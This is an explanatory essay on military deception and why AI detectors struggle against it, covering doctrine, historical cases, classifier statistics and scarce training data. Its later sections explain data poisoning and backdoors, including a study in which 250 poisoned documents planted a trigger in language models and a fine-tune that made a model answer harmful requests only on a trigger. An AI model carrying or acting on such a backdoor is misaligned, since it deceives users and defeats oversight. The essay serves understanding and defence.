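# Military deception and the difficulty of training AI systems to detect it

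## What is military deception, and what would a machine have to detect?

Military deception means deliberately misleading an enemy's decision-makers so that they act, or fail to act, to the deceiver's advantage. It works at three levels: objects, such as a dummy gun that stands in for a real one; plans, such as a real attack that draws attention away from a larger one; and reports, such as messages that a double agent sends to his supposed employers but that their enemy wrote. Armed forces now use machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, to find targets, combine sensor reports and advise commanders. Such software works well when new cases resemble the examples, but a deceiver tries to make sure that they do not.

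### The aim is an action

*Military Deception* (2012), a manual shared by the American armed services, defines deception as actions that mislead enemy decision-makers and so cause them to do, or not do, specific things that help the deceiver's mission. One of its six principles is that the objective is to cause the enemy to act or not act, "not just to believe certain things". Planners therefore ask what the enemy commander will see, what he will conclude and what he will do. In the manual's terms, the commander is the target, the false account meant for him is the deception story, and the channels that carry it to him, such as his own reconnaissance or spies, are conduits.

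Some definitions of deception require only an effect on belief. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) adopts the philosopher James Mahon's definition, under which one person deceives another by intentionally giving him a false belief or keeping a true one from him. By this definition, a gunner who takes a plywood gun for a real one has already been deceived. Under the military definition, the deception has worked only if it also changes what the enemy does, for example if the gunner wastes shells on the plywood or his commander sends a column by a longer road to avoid it. *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, includes both views in a sequence of three goals. The deceiver wants first to shape the target's beliefs, then to influence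 his actions, and finally to benefit from those actions. The study adds that people often call a deception successful once it has reached the first goal, although only the third shows whether it affected the course of events.

A detector can label every object correctly and miss the deception. A commander can know that each tank on the far bank is real and still defend the wrong sector, because the enemy can use real tanks to feign an attack.

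The machine's role in the decision process also matters. In *The Future of Deception in War*, a study of lessons from Ukraine, Ryan and Singer (2025) note that American doctrine normally treats the enemy's sensors and intelligence services as conduits to the decision-maker, not as the target. Software that sorts drone footage for an analyst is one such conduit. But Ryan and Singer also write that deception may aim at the human mind, the machines people rely on, or both. When a weapon fires on the software's output without a human decision, the distinction between conduit and target largely disappears.

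### Six ways to hide or to show

The standard catalogue of methods comes from Barton Whaley, an American scholar who also collected historical cases of deception. In *Cheating*, he and J. Bowyer Bell divide all deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three forms of each.

Masking hides a thing by blending it into its background. Soviet planners once moved a noisy submarine from Murmansk towards Cuba directly underneath a merchant ship, whose engines covered the sound, and for some time American listening devices missed it. Repackaging leaves the thing in view but changes its appearance. When Chinese forces entered the Korean War, they gave each formation the name of a smaller one, so a corps was called a division and a division a regiment. Dazzling confuses the enemy about the details of something he already knows is there. In 1944 General George Patton's staff could not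 conceal that his Third Army was moving to relieve Bastogne, since the volume of radio traffic alone gave it away, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which existed.

On the showing side, mimicking reproduces one or more characteristics of a real thing. A duck hunter's call copies the sound of a duck and nothing else about it. Ukrainian troops did something similar before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, when, as Ryan and Singer recount, drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. The trench fell, but the attackers also came from an unexpected direction and consisted entirely of robots, so the recordings' share in the result is unclear. Inventing creates a false thing with no particular original, as an anglerfish does with the small "fish" on the end of its filament. Decoying pulls attention away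 from something the enemy has already found: a bird flutters off as if injured and leads the predator away from her nest. (Soldiers use the noun more broadly, and a decoy in ordinary military usage is any false object that poses as a real one.)

Mimicry can take little effort because the deceiver need copy only the part of an object's signature (its shape, heat, radar return or radio traffic) that the observer's sensor picks up. Although showing something false always hides something too, hiding almost never involves showing anything false, so a system that searches for false objects will find nothing when the enemy has only concealed real ones.

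Bell and Whaley claim that their six categories cover every example of deception, but the boundaries between them are not always clear. They classify anti-aircraft guns that pass for parts of buildings as masking, but an insect that passes for a stick as repackaging. Two people labelling examples to train a machine could easily disagree about such cases.

### Confused, or confident and wrong

Daniel and colleagues instead sort deceptions by their effect on the target's uncertainty. Their "A-type" increases ambiguity. The deceiver presents several plausible threats, each too serious to ignore, and the target either waits for more information or spreads his forces thinly to cover them all. Plan Bodyguard, the Allied cover plan for the 1944 invasion of France, used many such deceptions, inventing threats to Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. They helped keep troops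 in Norway and the Balkans that Hitler needed in France.

"M-type" deception reduces ambiguity by making one wrong answer so attractive that the target commits his forces based on it. Before Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, German planners could not hide the build-up on the border, so they presented it as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. They also exploited Stalin's expectation that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before any attack, and Stalin became certain of the wrong answer.

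Pure cases of the M-type are rare, since prudent commanders keep something in reserve against other possibilities. Daniel and colleagues treat the two types as ends of a scale and observe that a deception usually drifts from misleading towards confusing when the target declines to make the choice the deceiver planned. The distinction survives in later American doctrine. *Military Deception*, a Federation of American Scientists note on a 2019 US Army manual, quotes delay and "operational paralysis" among the expected effects of the ambiguity-increasing kind.

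A detector facing an M-type deception may be confident in the wrong answer because the evidence is consistent, and reporting a high probability for that answer reinforces the error. Against an A-type deception, false alarms are themselves harmful. According to the joint manual, one way deception can degrade the enemy's information is by making him doubt his own intelligence systems. Software that flags many genuine objects as suspect would add to that doubt.

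### Operation Fortitude

The best-known example of the misleading kind is Operation Fortitude South, the part of Bodyguard that concerned the Channel coast. Its story was that the Allies would invade by crossing from Dover to the Pas-de-Calais, which English Heritage's *D-Day's Bodyguard* describes as the shortest and most obvious route. After the real landings began in Normandy on 6 June 1944, Fortitude South presented them as the preliminary to a much larger invasion at Calais.

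The Allies used several channels for the deception. British intelligence controlled the German agents in Britain, and its most famous double agent was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo. He had invented a network of sub-agents. According to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*, these fictional sub-agents reported before D-Day that the First US Army Group was building up in southern England under Patton's command, ready to attack Calais. The army group did not exist, but operators imitated its radio traffic, and History's *Operation Fortitude* adds that the messages described an advance on the Calais region in mid-July. Simulated troop concentrations in south-east England, rumours and the pattern of Allied bombing also pointed to Calais. A German analyst who compared these sources would have found that they agreed, but their agreement was weak evidence because the Allies had arranged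 them all.

Allied planners could also see which falsehoods the Germans had accepted, because codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, which the Germans thought was unbreakable.

Fortitude was meant to persuade the Germans not to move their forces. Daniel and colleagues write that powerful German army and Waffen-SS forces stayed around Calais for six weeks after D-Day to repel an invasion that the Allies never intended. The deception was not total, because Hitler and most of his generals went on considering other landing sites and had spread their divisions from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and colleagues place Fortitude South, just before the landings, about three-quarters of the way from confusion to complete misdirection. The Germans also had their own good reasons to expect a landing at Calais. Deceivers prefer to strengthen a belief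 that the enemy already holds, so it is hard to say how much of the six-week delay was due to the deception and how much to German preconceptions.

### How a classifier learns

Much of the software that might face such an enemy is built around a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign new inputs to categories. Suppose that an army wants one to tell tanks from lorries in aerial photographs. Engineers collect several thousand photographs, and people label each with what it shows. The computer treats a photograph as a long list of numbers, one or more for each point of the image, and passes them through a formula with many adjustable settings. The result is a score for "tank" and a score for "lorry". At first the scores are worthless. A training procedure compares each one with the correct label, computes a penalty for the mistake, and shifts the settings slightly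 in the direction that reduces the penalty. It repeats this many times over. In symbols, with photographs x₁ to xₙ and their labels y₁ to yₙ, training searches for the formula f that makes the average penalty

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

as small as possible, where L is large for a wrong answer and small for a right one.

This procedure never specifies what a tank is, so the classifier learns to rely on whatever distinguishes the two groups of photographs. That may be the gun and the tracks, but it may equally be the muddy ground where the tanks happened to stand.

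The engineers test the classifier on photographs they kept out of the training. If it mislabels 50 out of 1,000, its measured error is 5 per cent, and under ordinary sampling theory the true error rate is very probably within about one and a half percentage points of that. This estimate is reliable only if the 1,000 photographs are a random sample of the cases the classifier will be used on.

Training and testing therefore both assume that new cases come from the training distribution, with the same kinds of case in the same proportions and the same relation between appearance and truth. If that assumption fails, a small average penalty on old photographs gives no reason to expect a small one on new photographs, and a test measures performance on a population that the classifier may never see again.

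An enemy can raise a classifier's error rate just by using more decoys, without changing their design. Suppose a classifier mistakes 60 per cent of decoy tanks for real ones but errs on only 1 per cent of everything else. If decoys make up one in a hundred objects in the test photographs, the overall error is only about 1.6 per cent. If the enemy then sets out enough decoys to make up half of all the objects in view, the error rises to 30.5 per cent. The enemy can also raise the error rate on decoys above 60 per cent by building a new type that is out of distribution, meaning that no training photograph resembled it.

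*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine officer's thesis on deceiving military AI, quotes a description of statistical learning systems by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". A system with a low average error can still fail every time on particular inputs, and a deceiver looks for those inputs.

### Noise, honest error and deception

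False readings can come from noise or honest error as well as deception. Noise is variation that no one intends, such as haze over a road or static in a radio receiver. Honest error is a mistake by someone trying to get it right, such as a scout who counts the same column twice. Both can be frequent and harmful, but neither changes in response to who is watching or what equipment they use. Engineers can therefore train a system on hazy photographs and double-counted columns and expect later examples to look much the same. More observations usually help too, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

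A deceiver chooses what to show in response to the observer. In terms of the classifier above, he searches the appearances he has the means to create for one that makes the formula f give the answer he wants. If f changes, his best choice changes too. The submarine under the freighter was a response to microphones and would have been pointless against an enemy who did not listen. An adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it, is the most exact form of this idea. Extra observations lose much of their value because the deceiver can falsify several at once, as the Fortitude planners did.

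In computer security, for example, defenders set up honeypots, fake machines that attract intruders, and intruders have learned to recognise and avoid them by telltale signs. Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues (2024), in *WiP*, a work-in-progress paper with ideas from military deception, propose putting those signs on real machines so that intruders leave them alone. The better an intruder's honeypot detector, the more reliably this trick works, and it would have no effect on an intruder who had never learned the signs.

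Deception is distinct from the other two in principle, but how closely it responds to the observer varies. Standard green paint is designed to fool human eyesight in general and stays the same for years, so a classifier can learn to recognise green tanks from examples, much as it learns to cope with haze. Detection gets harder the more the deceiver knows about the particular detector and the faster he can change what he shows.

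### Object, plan and report

At the level of the object, the task is to decide whether a thing is what it appears to be. In 1513 the Flemish defenders of Tournai put up long strips of canvas painted to look like fortifications, to mislead the English about where the defences lay. A machine with this task needs examples of real and false walls. It has the great advantage that the right answer already exists at the moment of observation, and someone can find it by walking up to the canvas. Armed forces have used AI longest for work of this kind. Strom describes how Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017, began with software that helped analysts go through drone video, because cameras were producing more footage than people could watch. Finding objects in video is different from detecting false ones, however, because a system that learns only to spot walls will report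 the painted canvas as a wall.

With plans, the question is what the enemy means to do. Every German division on the Soviet border in 1941 was real, but Germany's explanation for their presence was false. A perfect object detector would have counted the divisions correctly without showing whether they were going to attack. Ground truth, the independently established fact against which engineers check a system's answers, is also much harder to obtain for plans. Intentions are not visible in images and may become known only after the battle. A commander can also change his plan partway through, as when a feint meets so little resistance that he turns it into the main attack. Militaries are nonetheless adopting AI for this kind of work. In April 2025 NATO's military headquarters announced that it had bought the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir developed out of Project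 Maven, to support intelligence fusion, targeting and planning.

To detect deception in a report, a system must judge both the statement and its source. Garbo's messages about Patton's army group were well-formed intelligence reports from an agent the Germans trusted, and the text may have contained nothing to distinguish them from honest ones. Project Maven's planners already foresaw uses in document processing and the analysis of ordinary language, and NATO's 2025 announcement included large language models, which process and write text. The natural way to automate the judgement is to score each source on its past accuracy, but a patient deceiver can earn a good score. The Florentine statesman Francesco Guicciardini, whom Bell and Whaley quote, recommended in the sixteenth century that a man be frank in ordinary dealings and deceive only in rare, important matters, because his reputation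 for honesty would then make the lie easy to believe. A system that scored such a man on his record would rate him as highly reliable when he lied.

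## Why is there so little data to train a detector on?

To recognise deception, a classifier needs past cases with correct labels. Large deceptions are rare, so there are few cases, and some are labelled wrongly because nobody noticed the deception. An enemy also tries to hide both his tricks and his real equipment until he needs them.

### Eighty-five deceptions in half a century

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) compares 168 military operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1968, 85 of which involved deception. Whaley classed 68 of the operations as strategic cases, in which surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle and the effects reached beyond the local commanders. Deception occurred in 57 of these and in 28 of the 47 tactical cases. The other 53 operations involved neither surprise nor deception.

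Whaley's main finding was that deception and surprise usually go together. A summary of his work printed with Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a paper from a 1972 seminar for American military planners, reports that deception was the main cause of, or a significant factor in, 82 per cent of the strategic surprises and 57 per cent of the tactical ones. The attacker lost one of 50 battles that began with intense surprise and 30 of 50 that began without surprise. These figures do not prove that surprise won the battles, since a commander who prepares a careful deception may prepare the rest of his attack carefully too.

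A set of 168 operations is large for a historian but tiny for machine learning. The ImageNet competition, for years the standard contest in recognising photographs, supplied about 1.2 million labelled training images in a thousand categories, so the average category had more than ten times as many examples as Whaley had deceptions. Engineers can now take a model already trained on a large general collection and adapt it with far fewer examples, so 85 might be enough for some narrow task. But Whaley's cases are less varied than one would expect from their number. Of the 67 strategic cases in his main tables, 40 come from the Second World War, and many of those involved the same armies and commanders. His entries are also histories, which record who expected what, which warnings arrived and how the battle went. They could help someone who studies plans, but a program that examines drone video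 cannot learn from them what an inflatable tank looks like.

Waiting for more cases would not help much. Whaley thought his list of strategic cases was almost complete, and it averages about 2.2 cases per year of war. At that rate, collecting a thousand would take more than 450 years of war.

### Wrong and missing labels

Only six of Whaley's cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. He had to identify the others himself, and from about halfway through the research he looked closely for signs of deception whenever a source reported surprise. He also treated lopsided casualties and unexpectedly good or bad results as clues. This was a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it made the label depend partly on the outcome, because he was less likely to notice a deception that failed and so surprised nobody. Only seven of his 57 strategic deceptions failed to produce surprise.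 He concluded that the deceiver almost always succeeds, however skilled the victim, but the real success rate may well be lower.

The opposite error is to label a deception honest because nobody discovered it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reports are deceptive and that analysts discover 12. The other eight go into the training data labelled "honest", and training then penalises the program for flagging reports like them. If a better detector later caught all 20, its testers would count eight of its correct detections as false alarms. The eight missed deceptions are probably the most skilful, so these errors do not cancel out as random ones might.

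Euan Davis and Cynthia Grabo describe a case of this kind. Davis directed the National Indications Center, a small American office that watched for signs of enemy attack, and Grabo worked on his staff. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union announced a series of military exercises in eastern Europe as cover for its preparations to invade Czechoslovakia. Such announcements had been accurate for years, so many American analysts believed these and reported the exercises as fact. Some reviews written after the invasion still described the exercises as if they had taken place, and even repeated the scenarios that the Soviet press had given for them. Anyone who built a training set from those reviews would have labelled the cover story as true.

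Correct labels can also take decades to obtain. Whaley counted 28 German divisions in the Balkans on the day of the Normandy landings, with no Allied division facing them. They were there because Hitler feared an invasion. Whaley could not tell whether the British had encouraged this fear, and the only direct evidence he knew of was a feint against Greece in 1943. He finished his research shortly before the British and American governments began to open their files on wartime deception. In 1980, Daniel and colleagues could list an invented threat to the eastern Mediterranean among the deceptions of Plan Bodyguard.

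Some accounts of deception are themselves false. A book published in Paris in 1950 under the name of a Soviet colonel, Cyrille Kalinov, quoted Marshal Zhukov on how the Soviets had lured Germany into resuming its attack on Moscow in November 1941. They had supposedly leaked a report that the Germans had destroyed 330 Soviet divisions. At least one later historian accepted the story. Whaley left it out because Kalinov never existed and a forger wrote the book.

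Armies have thrown away much of the evidence they collected about individual decoys. Whaley noticed that intelligence analysts worked hard to expose dummy tanks and guns, but only to correct their reports of the real ones. He found no map that showed how the dummies were arranged. An analyst who crosses out a false tank removes an example that a decoy detector would need, along with any hint the decoys' arrangement might give about the enemy's plan.

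Even a careful record of what one side observed leaves out the enemy's actual situation. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes tests of RAID, software that DARPA developed between 2004 and 2008 to estimate a concealed enemy's positions, intentions and deceptions. RAID used information fusion, which means combining reports from several sources into one estimate of the situation. Kott and Milks would have preferred to test it on real operations, but they found very few with data on the enemy that were detailed and certain enough.

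American officials complained of similar shortages at a 2018 conference. In Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*, Todd Myers of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that even Google did not have enough labelled training data. Deborah Frincke, then research director of the National Security Agency, said that an AI project needed people with the knowledge to establish ground truth. Her agency let analysts mark each of a program's findings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down so that the program could improve. This method produces labels with little extra effort, and it works when the analyst can recognise a mistake. In a deception, however, the enemy may have fooled the analyst, and his thumbs-up then trains the program to repeat his error.

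### Missing examples of the genuine article

A detector of fakes needs genuine examples as well as false ones. The reason is easiest to see from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. For some observed feature of a radio message, such as an odd rhythm in the signal, it is

likelihood ratio = P(feature, if the message is fake) ÷ P(feature, if the message is genuine).

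If a feature appears in 30 per cent of fakes and 3 per cent of genuine messages, it is ten times as common in fakes and is useful evidence. If it appears in 30 per cent of both, it is useless. An analyst with a thousand captured fakes and no genuine messages can't tell which is the case, because the sample shows only how often the feature appears in fakes.

Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal of the RAND Corporation apply this problem to war in a 2019 essay, also called *Military Deception*. They point out that proposed methods for spotting deepfakes, which are realistic images or other artefacts generated by software, look for subtle statistical differences between fakes and real examples. An enemy will therefore give his opponents as few chances as possible to collect real examples. He may also add the marks of a fake to his own genuine radio traffic until they are too common there to help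 identify fakes. The enemy himself has no such shortage of data, because he can record his own forces whenever he likes.

Enemies hold back new deceptions too. Davis and Grabo worried most about methods that the Soviet Union was "probably holding in reserve" for a war that threatened its survival. They thought the deceptions over Cuba in 1962 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave little idea of how the Soviet Union might deceive NATO before attacking it. A training set made from those two cases would have contained genuine, correctly labelled Soviet deceptions, but not any methods still held in reserve.

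### The arithmetic of rare deception

The base rate of deception is the share of all cases examined that are deceptive. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 (2 per cent) are deceptive. A detector catches 90 per cent of the deceptive reports and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 honest ones. It raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27 per cent of its alarms are correct.

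The same result follows from a general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Before the alarm, the odds that a given report is deceptive are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the two gives odds of 18 to 49.

For half the headquarters' alarms to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 49. With the catch rate still at 90 per cent, the detector could then wrongly flag only about 1.8 per cent of honest reports. For nine alarms in ten to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was that low, engineers would need to test about 1,500 honest reports without a single false alarm. The catch rate is even harder to check, because a test on 20 deceptive reports has a margin of error of about 13 percentage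 points. To find a thousand deceptive reports at this base rate, engineers would have to establish the truth of about 50,000 reports.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. The detector in the example judges 949 of the 1,000 reports correctly, but a program that called every report honest would get 980 right and never catch a lie. A training procedure that minimises the average penalty can push a detector towards calling everything honest. Engineers often respond by training on equal numbers of deceptive and honest reports, or by penalising a missed deception more heavily than a false alarm. If they also test on equal numbers, the results can mislead. With 500 deceptive and 500 honest reports, the same detector would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. *Advancing the Assessment of Automated Deception Detection Systems*, a paper on machines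 that judge whether a person means to deceive or do harm, criticises much of the research in its field for leaving out base rates and costs. Using theory and a real set of data, it concludes that this omission makes the machines look more accurate and useful than they are when malicious intent is uncommon.

A detector may still be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. In the example, analysts who check only the 67 flagged reports will read fewer than 7 per cent of all the reports and find 18 of the 20 deceptions. That is worthwhile if checking a report means sending a drone for another pass. But if a commander responds to an alarm by discarding the report or moving a brigade, the 49 false alarms could do more harm than the deceptions.

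The 2 per cent base rate is a guess, and the deceiver can change it. At a base rate of 10 per cent, two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be right, but at 0.2 per cent fewer than 4 per cent would be. Deceivers who follow Guicciardini's advice to lie seldom will keep the rate low. Davis and Grabo thought that the Soviet Union had seldom lied to the American president before it denied putting missiles in Cuba. Lying seldom also leaves few examples for training a detector from the channels that are most useful for deception.

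### How experts manage with few examples

Many people are also bad at detecting rare deceptions. Davis and Grabo thought the average American intelligence analyst was "almost totally unprepared" for a deception. The last three major warning problems before their talk were the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the invasion of Czechoslovakia and the 1969 border crisis between China and the Soviet Union. These were in different regions, so few analysts had worked on more than one of them.

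The closest study of how experts cope with having seen few examples of deception comes from accounting. In *Detecting Deception*, Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001) asked 24 partners in international accounting firms to review four cases, without telling them that each described a real company that had committed financial fraud. Many missed the manipulation, but a few detected it consistently. Individual auditors seldom meet fraud at work, so professional experience is unlikely to explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues argue that the successful auditors used general rules about deception learned in everyday life. When these auditors found an inconsistency in the accounts, they asked what the managers wanted and what the managers could have done to get it. In the researchers' view, the unsuccessful auditors lacked or misunderstood some of the accounting knowledge needed to apply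 those rules to financial statements.

To test the idea, Johnson and colleagues wrote a computer model that followed the proposed rules, and it detected the fraud in all four cases. They then introduced errors into the model to match those each auditor had made. The altered models reproduced 84 of the 96 results (one per auditor per case). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers based the errors on the same auditors' performance. A bigger limitation is that all four companies were guilty. An auditor who suspected everyone would have scored perfectly, so we can't tell from these cases how often the successful auditors would have accused an honest company. That rate matters a lot when deception is rare, as the example of the 1,000 reports shows.

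Still, the study suggests that a detector may need fewer examples of deception if it has good knowledge of the subject and of the deceiver's aims. A later experiment by Mark Peecher and Jessen Hobson, described by the University of Illinois News Bureau, also found that knowing what to look for helped. Veteran auditors listened to chief executives answering analysts' questions. When the researchers told them to listen for signs of negative emotion, their accuracy at spotting fraud rose from 43 to 70 per cent without any new training cases. The instruction might stop working if executives learned about it and rehearsed a calmer voice.

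Even experts are poor at allowing for rarity. Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) tested experienced red teamers, who play the attacker to test a system's defences, on a practice computer network. One server showed features of a known weakness, but in a setting where that weakness was extremely improbable. The red teamers tended to judge by the features and neglect the improbability. An analyst with the same habit could easily treat an alarm with a 27 per cent chance of being correct as near-certain, so it would help if the software displayed the probability alongside the alarm.

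### Manufactured examples

An army can also make its own data. The simplest way is to photograph its own tanks and decoys side by side and label each one correctly. Engineers can also build computer models of both and generate images of them from many angles, in different weather and at different temperatures. They control what goes into each image, so the labels are correct and take almost no work, and they can make as many images of a rare decoy as of a common one. Geist and Blumenthal describe another method, the generative adversarial network, in which one program generates fakes, a second tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other. Geist and Blumenthal expect that this method could produce realistic sensor signatures of important military targets. But the second program needs real examples, so the method can only add to an existing collection.

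Collecting data on deceptive plans requires a simulated opponent. In 1969 Whaley proposed playing matched sets of wargames with and without deception. Kott and Milks used games with a live opponent to test RAID. Five or six retired officers, in a separate room from the other players, commanded the enemy force without a script. In a typical game, 20 small teams of fighters hid and moved through a simulated city district two kilometres square, against an infantry force whose commander could see only part of what they did. The simulation recorded every fighter's true position, which gave the researchers the ground truth that real battles had not provided.

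Such games take a lot of time for the amount of data they produce. Each experiment took about four weeks, including preparation, and produced 20 to 30 games. At one experiment every six months, that is 40 to 60 games a year. Programs could play both sides and produce millions of games, but they would lack the retired officers' experience and inventiveness. Exercises with real troops are more realistic, but Kott and Milks found that researchers rarely had much control over their content, and that introducing new technology into them was difficult and expensive.

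Manufactured images have a trap of their own. If all the decoys in a training set are computer-generated and all the real tanks are photographs, the classifier can separate the two by the texture of the computer graphics and learn nothing about decoys. Engineers can avoid this by producing both kinds in the same way, but subtler differences between simulation and reality may remain. The possible damage has a simple mathematical limit:

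real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + D,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulation and reality assign to any set of labelled cases. Suppose that a detector makes errors in 2 per cent of simulated cases, but that 30 per cent of the objects it meets in the field are decoys of a type the simulation left out. Then D is at least 0.3, and the real error rate could be 32 per cent or more. The engineers cannot calculate D in advance, because that would require the very data on the enemy that they were trying to do without.

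More simulated examples of the known types leave D unchanged. D shrinks only when someone who has seen or thought of a missing type adds it. The retired officers in the RAID games could surprise the researchers with a new ambush, but only within a simulated city that other people had programmed. If the program could not represent a false radio network, for instance, no number of games would produce one.

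## Can the enemy shape the data a system learns from?

An enemy can also influence the examples that his opponent does collect. He can control what the opponent's sensors see before a war, which securing the database does not prevent, or he can insert false examples into the database itself. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for a DARPA programme on attacking battlefield AI in order to test it, lists these separately among eight points of attack.

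### What the enemy shows in peacetime

A radar warning receiver on an aircraft picks up radar pulses and compares them with a library of known radars. Intelligence services build much of that library by recording other countries' radars in peacetime. A country that expects this can keep some radar settings, known as wartime reserve modes, unused until war breaks out, so that the library lacks the signals aircrews will most need to identify.

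Fixed libraries are vulnerable to such modes, according to *Testing Cognitive Radar Systems* (2022), a sponsored article by the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz. The article is advertising, but the weakness follows directly from how the libraries are made. It recommends receivers that use machine learning, which engineers would train on a test bed that records, analyses and replays signals. But a test bed is a kind of simulation, and it can lack the same modes.

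A receiver that picks up a reserve mode may report an unknown signal, which at least warns its operators. A classifier that has to choose among known radars will pick the closest match, which could be a harmless one. Reserve modes also have drawbacks for their owner. Crews get less practice with settings they can't use openly. The enemy can also start recording a mode once it is in use, so the advantage is greatest at the start of a war.

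A deceiver can make unusual activity look normal instead of hiding it. In a 2020 article for The Forge, an Australian Defence Department website, Jacob Simpson considers a system that combines all of a force's sensor reports, learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. He suggests staging false patterns of activity until the system treats abnormal behaviour as normal.

Suppose such a system counts military lorries on a road and raises an alarm when a day's count is more than 30 per cent above the average of the previous 30 days. Normal traffic is 200 lorries a day, and preparations for an attack need 450. If the enemy jumps straight to 450, he sets off the alarm. If he increases traffic by 1 per cent a day, the count never rises more than about 16 per cent above the 30-day average, and he reaches 450 after 82 days without an alarm. A system that also compared each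 count with the same month of the previous year would detect the change, but it would raise more false alarms when traffic grew for innocent reasons.

Simpson points out that intruders already do something similar on computer networks, increasing their activity slowly so that security software accepts it. The same approach works on people. In 1968, American analysts believed false Soviet announcements about exercises because years of earlier announcements had been accurate.

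Simpson also expects engineers to train these systems largely on simulations, because no data exist for future wars. The simulations would be based on intelligence assessments of the enemy, so an enemy who misled the assessors could get them to "poison their own data". Simpson presents no experiment to support this argument, and he thinks the advantage would be brief because the system would adjust once fighting began. But a system that keeps learning from new observations also gives the enemy more chances to mislead it.

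### Mislabelled examples and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The simplest aim is to make the model less accurate overall. If an attacker relabels many photographs of tanks as lorries, the classifier learns from contradictory examples and gets worse at telling the two apart. Engineers with a clean test set would see the error rate rise and could discard the training data.

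A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's output, is harder to notice because the model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which a traffic-sign classifier misread a stop sign that carried a small visual mark, but still performed well on ordinary test data.

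In the tank example, the attacker would add photographs of tanks that carry a particular mark and label them "lorry". With n clean photographs and m poisoned ones, training then minimises

(total penalty on clean photographs + total penalty on poisoned photographs) ÷ (n + m).

None of the clean photographs contains the mark, so the classifier can learn that the mark means "lorry" as an exception to its other rules. This lowers its total error on the marked photographs without raising its total error on the clean ones. Random mislabelling is harder to learn because the false labels conflict with the true ones.

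A clean test set misses the backdoor for a related reason. If p is the share of test photographs that carry the mark, then

measured error = (1 − p) × error without the mark + p × error with the mark.

In a clean test set p is zero, so the second term disappears even if the backdoor works every time. A larger test set hardly helps. If the mark turned up by chance in one photograph in a million, a test on 10,000 photographs would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and even if it did, the engineers would see one extra error.

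### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share of training data the attacker controlled. By that measure, large language models looked fairly safe because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

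The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable settings). Larger models generally received more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

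The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the writing had noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, and the models wrote normally without the trigger.

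The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 per cent for one with 13 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger model. Earlier researchers had assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

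Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, they fine-tuned (trained further) an existing model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model usually still refused when the researchers used a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would probably have missed the attack.

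The main experiment planted a very simple behaviour that Anthropic describes as low-stakes. A more complicated behaviour might need more examples. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later safety training that commercial models go through, and they consider earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In an experiment where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

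None of the models had a military task. An outsider can publish text on the web for a language model's developers to collect, but he would find it much harder to add photographs to an army's private collection. The figure of 250 therefore can't be applied to a tank classifier. The study does suggest that an army should not count on a large amount of clean data to dilute a small amount of poison. (False documents that a language model reads after it has entered service are a different problem, since they leave its parameters unchanged.)

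### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

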